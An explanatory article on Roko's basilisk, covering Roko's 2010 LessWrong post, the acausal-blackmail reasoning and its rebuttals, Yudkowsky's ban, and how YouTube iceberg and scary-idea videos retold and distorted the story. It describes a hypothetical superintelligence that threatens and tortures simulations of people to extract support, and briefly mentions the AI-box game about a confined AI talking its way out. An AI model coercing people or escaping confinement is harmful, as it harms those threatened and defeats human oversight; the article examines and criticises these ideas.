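# How YouTube iceberg and scary-idea videos spread Roko's basilisk

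## What Roko's basilisk claims and what happened on LessWrong in 2010

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future AI would have reason to punish people who knew it might exist but did not do enough to help create it. Many people know the argument only through YouTube videos, but it comes from a 2010 post by Roko Mijic, who posted as Roko, on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum had close ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked on how to give a superintelligent machine safe goals. Forum users were still debating his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which held that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

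### What Roko wrote

Roko made the argument in the second of two posts about money and guilt. The first, on 22 July 2010, was about people who think that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else, and who then struggle to give all they can without neglecting the people they love. He posted the second, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", the next day. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* (2021) reproduces the central passage; RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki that is openly hostile to LessWrong. The threat in the passage is much narrower than the one-line definition above.

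Roko supposed that the future goes well and someone builds a benevolent superintelligence that follows CEV. He raised the ominous possibility, without predicting it, that this AI had committed in advance to punishing "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) and who gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. It would spare people who had ignored the subject and punish those who had tried to help but held something back, "say, the least generous half".

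In Roko's argument, a benevolent superintelligence might torture its own supporters because the threat of torture could save lives. More than 150,000 people die every day, so if the AI could prevent those deaths, each month of delay would mean around 4.5 million more. If fear of punishment brought in donations, and the donations helped build the AI sooner, an AI that simply added up harms and benefits might judge the punishment worth it. Roko called this unjust, and also "oh-so-very utilitarian".

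Some of the donors might be dead by then, so in RationalWiki's account the AI builds simulations of them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulations for it. This should only frighten people who think an accurate copy of them is them, a view of identity that Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong.

Roko also noticed that a donor who gives more to escape punishment shows that threats work on them, which gives the AI more reason to threaten them. His solution, which explains the post's title, relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky favoured this interpretation, in which reality keeps branching and every possible outcome happens in some branch. A donor could firmly resolve to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. In some branch, a version of that donor would win and donate the money, so the donor would meet their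 obligation for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked Roko if he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. In the comments, he called the argument a reason to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk means existential risk). Another commenter pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's door than to bring in more donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob.

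### How a threat could work without contact

Roko used decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, to explain how an AI that does not exist yet could threaten anybody. He drew in particular on arguments about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, since it earns $15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, only what a choice physically causes matters, so each player should defect, and two players who follow the theory get $1 each.

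If someone plays against an exact copy of themselves, both will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, and defecting looks silly. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a theory that handles such cases. It considers logical links between agents' decisions as well as physical causes, so an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place. Yudkowsky lists mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma among the theory's results. The reasoning doesn't require the two players to meet, or even to live at the same time.

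Roko saw that the same link might carry threats. For example, an agent named Alice might have the complete source code of a future agent, Bob, and be certain that someone will run it one day. According to the code, Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Having read the code, Alice seems to have a reason to leave the money, even though no message has passed between them. This is acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works because the victim predicts what the blackmailer would do.

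Whether it works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, he would leave Alice alone, because by the time he is running she has either paid or not, and hurting her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he can reason differently. Alice modelled him accurately, so she was in effect running a copy of him in her head, and that copy made the same decision he makes now. If he is the sort of agent who wouldn't punish her, she predicted that and kept the money. He therefore has, or seems to have, a reason to be the sort of agent who punishes.

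In Roko's argument, the donor is Alice and the AI is Bob. This also explains why he thought the AI would go after people who had considered the argument. They have at least some chance of modelling the AI, whereas a threat cannot influence someone who has never imagined it. By Roko's logic, reading his post put people at greater risk, so the post became known as an information hazard, meaning information that can do harm once people know it or spread it.

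### Why the argument fails

Unlike Alice, who has Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, a real donor has neither the AI's source code nor certainty that it will exist. Most of the argument's problems come from this difference. Yudkowsky, whose theory Roko borrowed, set out his main objections on Reddit in 2014.

Yudkowsky began with the obstacle he considered most blatant. Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and gains it nothing, because the future cannot cause the past. He conceded that this objection is not decisive. It relies on causal decision theory, and any theory that lets agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also gives a reason to doubt it.

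Yudkowsky's further objections apply even to someone who accepts timeless decision theory. Separated agents can cooperate only if each knows a lot about how the other decides, even when both want to cooperate. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human, and adds that a person who "simulates" one is telling themselves a story based on their own fears. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it saved the resources needed to carry it out, so the victim would have to know a great deal about the AI to rule out a bluff.

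In an example with invented numbers, the AI loses 1 unit by punishing people, which changes nothing afterwards, and would gain 10 units from the help it hopes to win. A few people always refuse to help, so an AI that has committed itself to punishing always loses the 1 unit.

| What people can do | AI really commits to punish | AI does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| They can verify the commitment, and they give in to it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
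| They cannot verify it, but help out of fear anyway | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| They cannot verify it, and they ignore it | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| They can verify it, but refuse to give in to blackmail | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The commitment to punish benefits the AI only in the top row. In the second row, people are terrified and give the AI everything it wanted, but it still does better by not punishing anyone. Their fear comes from their own idea of the AI, which is the same whether or not the real AI would follow through.

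In this example, let *d* be the amount by which a real commitment, rather than an imagined one, raises the chance that people help. The AI's expected gain from committing is 10*d* − 1, so a defender of the argument would have to show that *d* is greater than 0.1. But *d* is zero for people who cannot tell a committed AI from an uncommitted one.

A defender might reply that the help is worth far more than 10 units. If it were worth 10,000, *d* would only need to exceed one in ten thousand, and perhaps human guesses about future AIs are that good. But the argument then resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century case for believing in God because the possible reward and punishment outweigh any finite sacrifice. The standard reply to Pascal, that there are many possible gods, also applies here. For every imagined AI that punishes people who gave too little, one can imagine another that punishes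 people who gave at all, and nobody has grounds for thinking that human guesses match the first AI better than the second. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion. RationalWiki reports that in 2020 Roko compared his own argument to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods reply defeats it.

The bottom row of the table represents a different defence, refusing to give in. If an agent reliably ignores blackmail, blackmailing it gains nothing, and a blackmailer who can predict this will not try. From the start, Yudkowsky recommended accepting the acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignoring all the threats. This is sensible advice, but he admitted in 2010 that he could not yet formally prove that his decision theory implied this policy. The objection from ignorance looks stronger, because it does not depend on anyone finishing the decision theory.

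None of this fully answers Roko's complaint about CEV. Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that pursued humanity's considered wishes would not use them, and that if a design seemed likely to, he would build a different one. LessWrong users were still arguing about it in the comments on *BOOK DRAFT* (2011), the opening of a planned book on ethics and superintelligence. One commenter called Roko's scenario a failure mode of CEV. Another did not expect CEV to include it, and said that general safety procedures, which would stop the AI from running if humanity's wishes turned out to be bad, would prevent it anyway. Critics in the thread replied that such procedures could be added to any design, so they were no reason to prefer CEV. This objection seems right, and a person can accept it and still find the punishing AI absurd.

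### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's first response to the post was much less patient than his later ones. In a comment written partly in capital letters, he called Roko an idiot and told him not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He also announced there that he was banning the post, which he treated as a potential information hazard. RationalWiki reports that he deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. In its place he left a notice asking users to drop the subject and warning that he would ban further comments on it.

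Roko left the site and removed everything else he had written there. He returned briefly in December 2010 under a different username and said he wished he had never come across these ideas. He still took the danger somewhat seriously, and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at around 1 in 500.

The argument had no settled name when Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. In the following months, people mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original post, jimrandomh, had already noticed a resemblance to David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which "basilisks" are images that kill whoever looks at them. Langford took the word from the legendary serpent with a deadly gaze. RationalWiki traces the full phrase "Roko's basilisk" to a comment that the user cousin_it left under *BOOK DRAFT* in February 2011, and dates its rise in Google searches to late 2012.

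Moderators kept removing discussion of the topic from LessWrong, though not always successfully. About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and joined the argument there. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published a wiki page explaining what Roko had said.

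## How iceberg and scary-idea videos brought the story to YouTube

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, and on 19 December the channel Countdown Central uploaded "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man", a list video that included the basilisk. Know Your Meme's *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of memes, gives only the day and month of the upload, but its chronology points to 2015. Elon Musk and the musician Grimes put the basilisk in the celebrity news more than two years later, so their publicity can't have first brought it to YouTube.

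A list video is a simple forerunner of the two formats that suit the story best. It moves quickly through many items, like an iceberg video, and is billed as frightening, like a scary-idea video.

### How the two formats work

An iceberg video starts from a chart, often made by someone else, that shows an iceberg cut into horizontal tiers with names written on each. Wendigoon, a YouTuber who built his channel on these videos, told Tubefilter's *Creators On The Rise* that the chart opens with fairly well-known things and that the entries get more obscure or more gruesome further down. His example was a chart of disturbing films, with *The Conjuring* and *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* at the top, illegal films further down, and snuff films at the bottom.

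The chart is only a list of names, many of which mean nothing to an outsider. The narrator goes down the tiers and briefly summarizes each name. The Daily Fandom's *What You Don't Know About YouTube* describes several examples from 2020 and 2021. In one, from December 2020, the YouTuber Parallel Pipes explains a Reddit user's chart about YouTube itself, and near the bottom he reaches a community that seems to exist to hate monkeys. The lower tiers aren't always dark. In a chart about the rapper Tyler, the Creator, one entry on the third level below the surface is that the tenth song on each of his albums is a double track.

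An entry's depth therefore shapes what the viewer expects before the narrator has explained it, but depth is not a very reliable guide, because these charts present serious thought experiments and jokes in the same way. In July 2021 the blogger Vertigo22 set out to explain 500 entries from two conspiracy charts, including the one that Wendigoon used. At the very bottom of Wendigoon's chart was "Hiring A Hitman On Yourself", and Vertigo22 could find nothing more to it than the name. Another entry was the Charley Project, a real database of missing people. Vertigo22 found no conspiracy theory about it and guessed that someone had added it because the name sounded sinister. The entries also included the butterfly effect, a respectable idea from chaos theory.

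A scary-idea video is entirely about one theory. It typically has a warning, a story about where the theory came from, and a twist that gives the viewer a personal reason to worry about it.

Horror writers on the web were already using the warning as a device. In September 2017, seven years after Yudkowsky's alarm, the horror site The Ghost in My Machine published an entry on the basilisk by Lucia (2017) in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*. The entry opens with a mock content warning that reading on may doom the reader to endless existential nightmares. Lucia files the basilisk under "Information Hazard" and describes it under headings such as "Appearance" and "Modus operandi", as though it were a monster in a case file.

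Popular science writers also use the device. James Felton's 2025 article for the website IFLScience, *Roko's basilisk*, has a headline about a thought experiment "You Might Regret Reading About". Just below it is a warning, which Felton attributes to Roko, that anyone who still wants to know more deserves what they get. If the attribution is correct, the showmanship goes back to Roko, who came up with the argument.

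### Why the basilisk suits both

LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, states the argument in a single sentence, which an iceberg narrator can read out in a few seconds before going on to the next entry. The sentence sounds complete, though it leaves out how the decision theory works.

The forum's ban on discussing the idea also gives people who make iceberg charts a strong reason to place it far down. For scary-idea videos, the events of July 2010 provide a plot, with a mysterious post, a furious founder and a deletion.

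Roko's basilisk differs from most frightening theories because it threatens people who know about it. Most others leave the listener as safe as before. One entry that Vertigo22 explains, for example, is a giant monster eating the stars in the Boötes Void, a huge and nearly empty region of space, and hearing about the monster doesn't put the viewer in any more danger. A narrator who has just explained Roko's argument, however, can tell viewers that they are now targets. Unlike a warning about gore or bad language, this warning follows from the argument itself.

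The warning in these videos is best read as entertainment, like the claim that a ghost story "really happened" to a friend of a friend. It doesn't hold up as a real warning, because a short YouTube summary can't teach anyone to predict a superintelligence's decisions. It would also be odd for a narrator who believed in the danger to broadcast it to as many people as possible, though a true believer might reply that spreading the threat helps the AI.

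### From Countdown Central to The Why Files

Four videos show in outline how the story spread on YouTube. They are an incomplete set of dated examples, so the gaps between them mean little. The first row comes from Know Your Meme. The second comes from *How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk* (2022), a page on TheTVDB, a user-edited database of television and web series. The third comes from Isaac Arthur's own page for his episode, *Roko's basilisk*, and the last from another TheTVDB page, also titled *Roko's basilisk*.

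| Date | Channel or host | Title | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2015 | Countdown Central | "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man" | not listed |
| 30 September 2022 | Kyle Hill | "How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk" | 13 minutes |
| 4 July 2024 | Isaac Arthur | "Roko's Basilisk: Dangerous Knowledge & All-Powerful AI" | not listed |
| 13 March 2026 | The Why Files | "Roko's Basilisk: The Forbidden Thought Experiment" | 30 minutes |

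The celebrity publicity came between the first two videos, but Grimes had already used the idea in October 2015, about eight weeks before the Countdown Central video. In her music video for "Flesh Without Blood", she plays a character named Roccoco Basilisk. She told the music site Fuse that an artificial intelligence tortures the character forever, and that the character is also a bit like Marie Antoinette. The name is a pun on rococo, the ornate style of 18th-century France.

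Musk thought of the same pun years later. According to Know Your Meme, the celebrity news site Page Six reported on 7 May 2018 that he had been planning to make the joke online, found that Grimes had already made it, and contacted her. He tweeted "Rococo basilisk" the same day. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* had mentioned the basilisk the month before. On 28 November, Grimes released the video for "We Appreciate Power", a song in praise of an all-powerful AI that will reward its supporters. The video drew more than 400,000 views and 4,200 comments within 48 hours. Know Your Meme created its page on the basilisk on 30 November.

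Very little of this publicity included the argument, but it gave many people a strange name to look up. Musk's tweet was two words long, and the pun in the music video made sense only to people who already knew the reference. Some of the coverage went further. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* used the couple to introduce Newcomb's paradox, a 1960 puzzle about decisions and prediction that underlies much of the theory Roko drew on. But one of its subheadings calls the basilisk "terrifying", the same word Slate used in a 2014 headline.

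By September 2025, people could joke about the name "Roko's basilisk" without explaining it. Videos of Rocco Bassilico, an eyewear executive who works on Meta's AI glasses, were circulating that month. An X user posted one and wrote that the executive's name was "rokos basilisk" and that he was making AI that people put on their bodies. The post got more than 10,000 likes in a day. Most of the people who liked it presumably understood the reference, but we can't tell from the likes where they had learned it.

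Kyle Hill, a science presenter, used the scary framing to draw viewers to a rebuttal. In the description of his 2022 video, he calls the basilisk a chilling threat "if you take it seriously", then asks whether anyone should and promises to beat it with logic. The title reveals the outcome, so judging by the title and description, this is the least frightening of the four videos.

Isaac Arthur, who makes long videos about the future, returned to the subject of danger in 2024 with a video that has "Dangerous Knowledge" in its title. In the description, he suggests that future dangers may be able to reach into the past without a time machine. That line is a decent teaser for acausal blackmail, though nothing in the theory literally travels backwards. The text above it offers a 30-day free trial of a learning website, which sponsored the video.

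The Why Files, a channel about mysteries, used every part of the format in 2026. Its episode description opens with the 2010 post, people having nightmares within hours and a founder deleting the post. It then presents the idea, followed immediately by the twist: "Now that you know, you're already in its crosshairs." The rest links the basilisk to a cult, real violence and six deaths. The channel released the episode as a podcast the same day, and its title on Audioboom, *The Murder Cult Started By A Banned Post*, keeps the ban but drops the basilisk's name.

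People who make videos about the subject can approach it differently. The AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira recorded a long debate with Roko himself, *Alignment is easy and Roko's Basilisk*. Although Shapira put the basilisk in the title, the chapter list shows that they reached it after an hour and 42 minutes, having already discussed whether AI is easy to align with human goals, how market incentives affect safety and when human-level AI might arrive. The basilisk is one topic among many, and its chapter runs for a little under 12 minutes, almost as long as Hill's whole video.

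### Wendigoon and the conspiracy iceberg

The best-known iceberg series belongs to Wendigoon, who was a pre-med student in Tennessee when he started his channel in 2020. His first dozen or so videos got 10 or 20 views each in the days after he posted them. On 20 November 2020 he uploaded "The Conspiracy Theory Iceberg", his first video to pass 1,000 views. He had no microphone and was filming on an iPhone.

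The YouTuber blameitonjorge had uploaded a 58-minute iceberg video about lost films and programmes a week before Wendigoon's conspiracy video, and Vertigo22 remembered seeing the conspiracy chart itself in about 2019. Wendigoon showed that a newcomer could build a channel on iceberg videos. The conspiracy video got him started, and each iceberg that followed did better than the last. His breakthrough came in February 2021, when his 80-minute video on the disturbing-film chart reached a million views in a week. When Tubefilter interviewed him, about two years after he began, his channel was getting more than 15 million views a month.

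TheTVDB lists 57 videos on his channel for 2021, and 27 of them have "iceberg" in the title. Fourteen belong to the conspiracy series and run for nearly seven and a half hours in total. He had already covered the upper tiers in 2020, and he finished the series on Christmas Day 2021. He told Tubefilter that icebergs let him cover a lot of information at once and that a typical video took him three or four days of research, which can't leave much time for each of the dozens of unrelated entries.

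Whether he covers the basilisk anywhere in the series is unconfirmed. The titles give only part numbers, and no title from 2021 names it. Two of his videos cover related ideas. On 24 January he posted "The SCP Iceberg Explained (COGNITOHAZARD)", about a collaborative horror-writing project whose authors use that word for things that harm whoever perceives them, much like the warning attached to the basilisk. On 11 February he posted "The Game that can Destroy the World: AI in a Box", about a game Yudkowsky made famous, which explores whether a confined AI could talk a person into letting it out. He could easily have mentioned the basilisk in that video, but the title isn't evidence that he did.

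The evidence is therefore weaker for iceberg videos than for scary-idea videos. The basilisk fits the iceberg format very well, and Wendigoon's videos show how large the format's audience became. But the videos known to have covered the basilisk are a countdown and several single-topic videos, so Wendigoon's millions of views aren't evidence of how many people heard about Roko.

### What view counts leave out

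Even when a video certainly covers the basilisk, its view count doesn't measure how many people learned the idea, because one person can watch it several times. Total views for a series overcount people even more, since a fan who watched all 14 of Wendigoon's 2021 conspiracy videos added at least 14 views.

View counts also don't measure how much of a video people watched, which matters most for iceberg videos because the strange material comes last. If a video with a million views gets to the basilisk an hour in, and a quarter of those plays last that long, the entry has 250,000 plays at most.

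View counts also keep growing after a video is published. Those early Wendigoon videos with 10 or 20 views have many more now, because people who found him later went back to them. The current total for the Countdown Central video would likewise combine viewers from 2015 with everyone who has watched it since, so it couldn't show how widely the story had spread before Musk's tweet. Figures for whole genres don't measure the story's spread either. YouTube's *Hour-long & Lovin' it* (2025) reports more than 200 million views in 2024 for videos related to video essays, which shows an appetite for long videos but doesn't separate out those about icebergs or the basilisk.

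The hardest thing to find out is whether viewers already knew the idea, but the titles offer a hint. "How to Defeat Roko's Basilisk" means most to someone who has heard of Roko's basilisk, so a good part of Hill's audience may already have known about it. Viewers could click on "10 Scariest Theories Known to Man", or on a podcast about a murder cult, without having heard of it. If that guess is right, a list video with a modest number of views could have introduced more people to the basilisk than a video with its name in the title and many more views.

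## How the videos tell the 2010 story and where the record differs

Viewers who first hear of the basilisk on YouTube also pick up a partly accurate story about 2010. The Why Files, for instance, correctly says in its episode description, which Audioboom and TheTVDB both carry, that deleting Roko's post "only made it spread faster". The description also contains claims that are wrong or only half right, most of them much older than the video. But the description is an advert, and the half-hour episode may well be more careful.

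### The nightmares

"Within hours, people were having nightmares," according to The Why Files. The 2010 documents mention only one person having nightmares, and that was before Roko posted. Roko wrote in the post that somebody at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about the punishing AI "to the point of having terrible nightmares". He was answering the objection that nobody would take the idea seriously enough to act on it.

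The idea was already circulating before Roko published his post, so someone could have lost sleep over it by then. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people at the institute, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like it by July 2010. Stuart Armstrong had introduced acausal blackmail in a post that March, drawing on what Yudkowsky had said at a workshop there.

Some writers wrongly credit the nightmares sentence to Yudkowsky. He quoted it at the start of his angry reply, and in copies that lose the quotation formatting, he appears to have written it. Felton's article for IFLScience prints it as Yudkowsky's own words. The mistake makes the forum's founder seem to be reporting a reaction to the post, which is much closer to the video's version.

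The record partly supports the video. In the notice he left in place of the post, Yudkowsky wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He gave no number or details, and he had a reason to stress the harm because he was justifying the deletion. But according to RationalWiki, the post was deleted within four hours, so a narrator could fairly say that some readers were distressed within hours.

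### Why Yudkowsky banned the post

The version of the story most embarrassing for LessWrong is that Yudkowsky banned the post because he believed it. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 blog post, quotes a passage in which Carl Brown, of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, leans towards this version. Brown calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. He also gets something right by quoting LessWrong's explanation that the ban was part of a general policy against spreading potential information hazards.

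In a comment of 24 July 2010, which Know Your Meme reproduces, Yudkowsky explained that he banned the post because he didn't want it to give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against people who thought about them in enough detail. The first reason would hold even if the argument were nonsense, but the second only makes sense if thinking about a superintelligence has some chance of giving it a motive. He also wrote there that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought".

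Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit on 4 August 2014. He wrote that he was shocked when Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, promptly posted it on the public internet. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He was worried about the whole class of similar ideas, because somebody might fix one of them and readers had nothing to gain from any of them.

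Yudkowsky compared the post to the images in "BLIT", the story that gave basilisks their modern meaning. According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, a man named Robbo in the story paints a deadly image on a wall as an act of terrorism. Yudkowsky pointed out that the good characters try to remove such images. By his reasoning, it did not matter whether Roko's basilisk worked.

Yudkowsky's 2010 comment mostly supports the account he gave four years later, when he was defending his reputation and so not an ideal witness. Its blackmailers are "distant superintelligences" in general. The friendly AI he hoped to build appears only as a protector, which would handle any worthwhile acausal deals and probably cancel out the effects of blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the blackmailers knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

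Still, Yudkowsky was less certain in 2010 than the 2014 account might suggest. He wrote in the deletion notice that the post should go even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". The word "hopefully" suggests he hadn't ruled out that some of it was true. He thought some version of the idea might be dangerous and acted on that fear, but he did not expect Roko's AI to torture anybody. He has admitted that he failed to make this difference clear while he was shouting, and RationalWiki quotes him calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

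Red Web's *Could This Thought Experiment Harm You?* (2024) comes closest to this. In the description of the 50-minute episode, Red Web asks what would follow if "simply knowing a piece of information could put you at risk", and treats the basilisk as one example of an information hazard. Yudkowsky worried about the same general question, which Red Web leaves open.

When the ban ended, LessWrong users argued about how much belief in an idea a ban on it implies. One compared Yudkowsky to a programmer who sees no security hole in some code but adds protections anyway. Another replied that programmers find holes by letting other people examine the code, so secrecy makes it less safe. The first comparison is a decent explanation for deleting a post in a hurry, but it explains a five-year ban much less well, because five years was plenty of time to examine the idea.

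### What LessWrong users believed

Roko's readers mostly rejected the argument. This claim comes from LessWrong's wiki, which has an obvious interest in making its community look sensible, but RationalWiki, which has the opposite interest, agrees that the comments under the post contained extensive refutations. RationalWiki also states that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, though it criticizes them for advocating nearly all of the argument's premises.

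RationalWiki also has evidence that some people took the idea seriously. It reports that commenters complained that just reading Roko's post had made them more likely to be punished, and that some users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could copy them. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. Roko himself was frightened enough to wish he had never learned about it.

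The only numbers come from a 2016 survey that asked members of LessWrong's scattered community whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but put it down to being a general worrier | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one in five survey respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, which is a lot for an argument this weak. RationalWiki concedes that the participants selected themselves, so the figures don't represent the whole community, but it still takes them as a sign of "ongoing concern". That reads too much into the result, since someone who was anxious for one evening in 2010 would also have answered yes. The survey also had no question about whether respondents accepted the argument, and RationalWiki itself describes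 people who were badly distressed while fairly sure the idea was silly.

Outsiders have found it hard to judge how seriously people took Roko's basilisk. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) says this is unclear, and describes the basilisk as absurd to the typical person and now basically a meme for mocking LessWrong. The evidence suggests that a minority worried, a few of them badly, and that most people who discussed the argument thought it failed.

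### Whom the AI would punish

In The Why Files' description, the AI will punish "everyone who knew it was coming but did nothing to help". The channel then tells viewers that they are already targets, without the condition that they failed to help. In Roko's version, the targets were potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than everything they could. He put the chance of the AI punishing a random person who dismisses such talk as nonsense at "essentially zero".

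The two versions give different answers for the people in the middle.

| Person | Roko's post | The Why Files' description |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the danger seriously and gives everything | Safe | Safe |
| Takes it seriously and gives a lot, but holds some back | At risk | Safe |
| Takes it seriously and gives nothing | At risk | At risk |
| Hears about it and dismisses it as nonsense | Almost certainly safe | At risk |

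Roko thought people like the typical viewer, who watches the video and dismisses the idea, had practically nothing to fear. He was afraid for generous donors, who are safe in the video's version because they did something to help.

The claim that hearing about the basilisk puts viewers at risk has a source in Roko's post. He wrote that if people gave more in order to avoid punishment, the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish you". But those people were already reasoning about the AI's decisions and changing their behaviour in response, which involves much more than hearing a narrator summarise the idea.

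RationalWiki's article contains both versions of who is punished. Its opening lines include people who "merely knew about the possible development" of the AI. Further down, it says the threat technically applies only to people who knew how important the task was and didn't help enough. A script based only on the opening lines would roughly match what The Why Files tells its audience.

The warning to the audience also predates the videos. *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, quotes RationalWiki at length and then warns newcomers that the post may have put a perfect future simulation of them in danger of eternal torture. It went up on 15 June 2014, eighteen months before Countdown Central's list of scary theories.

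### Whether Roko wanted people to build it

Many retellings present Roko as urging people to help the AI, though he wanted nobody to build it. The website Outer Places reported that he wanted everyone to work on appeasing an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider drew the moral that its readers had better help the robots. In a 2018 episode of *Silicon Valley*, the character Gilfoyle gives the basilisk as his reason for deciding to work on a new AI.

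The mistake is easy to make because both conclusions start from the same conditional, "if people build this AI, it will punish those who held back". Someone who is sure the AI is coming will take the threat as a reason to help build it. Roko thought people could still choose what to build, so he took the threat as a reason to choose a different design.

The video descriptions don't attribute the recruiting version to Roko, but most of them leave out his conclusion, which makes the threat sound like a demand. The exception is Kyle Hill's description on TheTVDB, where he asks whether logic can stop the basilisk "before it's ever built". That is roughly what Roko wanted, though Hill doesn't credit him with that aim there.

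One part of the post partly supports the popular version. Roko's lottery scheme offered frightened donors a cheap way to give, while he argued that the AI that made the scheme necessary should never exist.

RationalWiki probably helped spread the confusion. In 2015 its article introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to get people to accept certain ideas about superintelligence, or even donate money. LessWrong users objected that nobody had ever produced an example of a person using it that way. The 2021 version is somewhat better, since it says further down that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV, but its introduction still presents the basilisk as a reason to support the cause.

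### Whether people in AI still avoid the subject

The Why Files ends its description by promising to explain why "some of the most powerful people in AI still won't talk about it". It names nobody, so the claim can't be disproved. People closer to the story do talk about it. Yudkowsky has explained his objections in public, Musk has joked about it, and Roko discussed it on a show about AI risk. In *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, Shapira openly introduces Roko as the man whose thought experiment made Yudkowsky "freak out".

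One LessWrong commenter on *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* allows that studying scenarios like the basilisk might lead to progress on whether acausal interaction is possible, but calls it "a dreary topic" and considers other problems with superintelligence much more real and urgent. Such boredom would explain much of the silence from powerful people, which outsiders could mistake for fear.

The claim was truer in 2014, when Yudkowsky wrote that he was explaining his objections with some reluctance and keeping others to himself in case the ones he had given turned out to be flawed. He even thought that experts on a real information hazard should never explain in public why it fails, because somebody might use the explanation to repair it. A narrator could have honestly presented this secrecy as a mystery, but only as one about what one man was withholding more than a decade ago.

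### Where the errors came from

Most of these errors go back to the years of the ban. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote in RationalWiki's article on LessWrong that an idea was so horrible Yudkowsky had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. The editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's reaction, and LessWrong users couldn't correct the claim on their own forum because the ban also covered corrections.

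The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. A LessWrong user, sarcastically answering the question *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama* (2022), blamed RationalWiki for everything that followed. The user wrote that RationalWiki ranked so high on Google that anyone who looked up LessWrong found the story, and that every journalist who wrote about the forum then repeated it.

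RationalWiki's editors describe their role differently. They say they started the article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss, and RationalWiki was almost the only place that mentioned it. The article's long section for worried readers lists the unlikely assumptions the basilisk needs, repeats Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail, and suggests a therapist for anyone who is still anxious. The editors also point out that the discussions Yudkowsky's moderators removed consisted mostly of counterarguments, so the ban took reassurance away from the people who most needed it.

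This defence is fairly convincing. The anonymous editor got the story wrong, but the article improved. By June 2014, the text that the MetaFilter post quotes already said that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but refused to explain why. The sarcastic answer on LessWrong is fair only to the first version.

A month after the MetaFilter post, on 17 July 2014, the magazine Slate published an article by David Auerbach under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach was more careful in the article itself. He wrote that Yudkowsky suppressed the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed the basilisk existed or ever would. He also told readers that it posed no threat to anyone who rejected the theories behind it. His weakest claim was that at least some LessWrong members believed all of those theories and were therefore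 in danger. According to LessWrong's wiki page, his only evidence for this was the moderation itself.

The headline spread much more widely than the qualifications. Hill's description quotes a very similar phrase, "most dangerous thought experiment", without naming a source. The article *Roko's basilisk*, on the website Grunge, cites Slate for the claim that the post caused so much "uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted the whole thread. The deletion notice partly supports that claim, but Grunge's sentence omits Yudkowsky's other reason, his fear of giving a superintelligence a motive.

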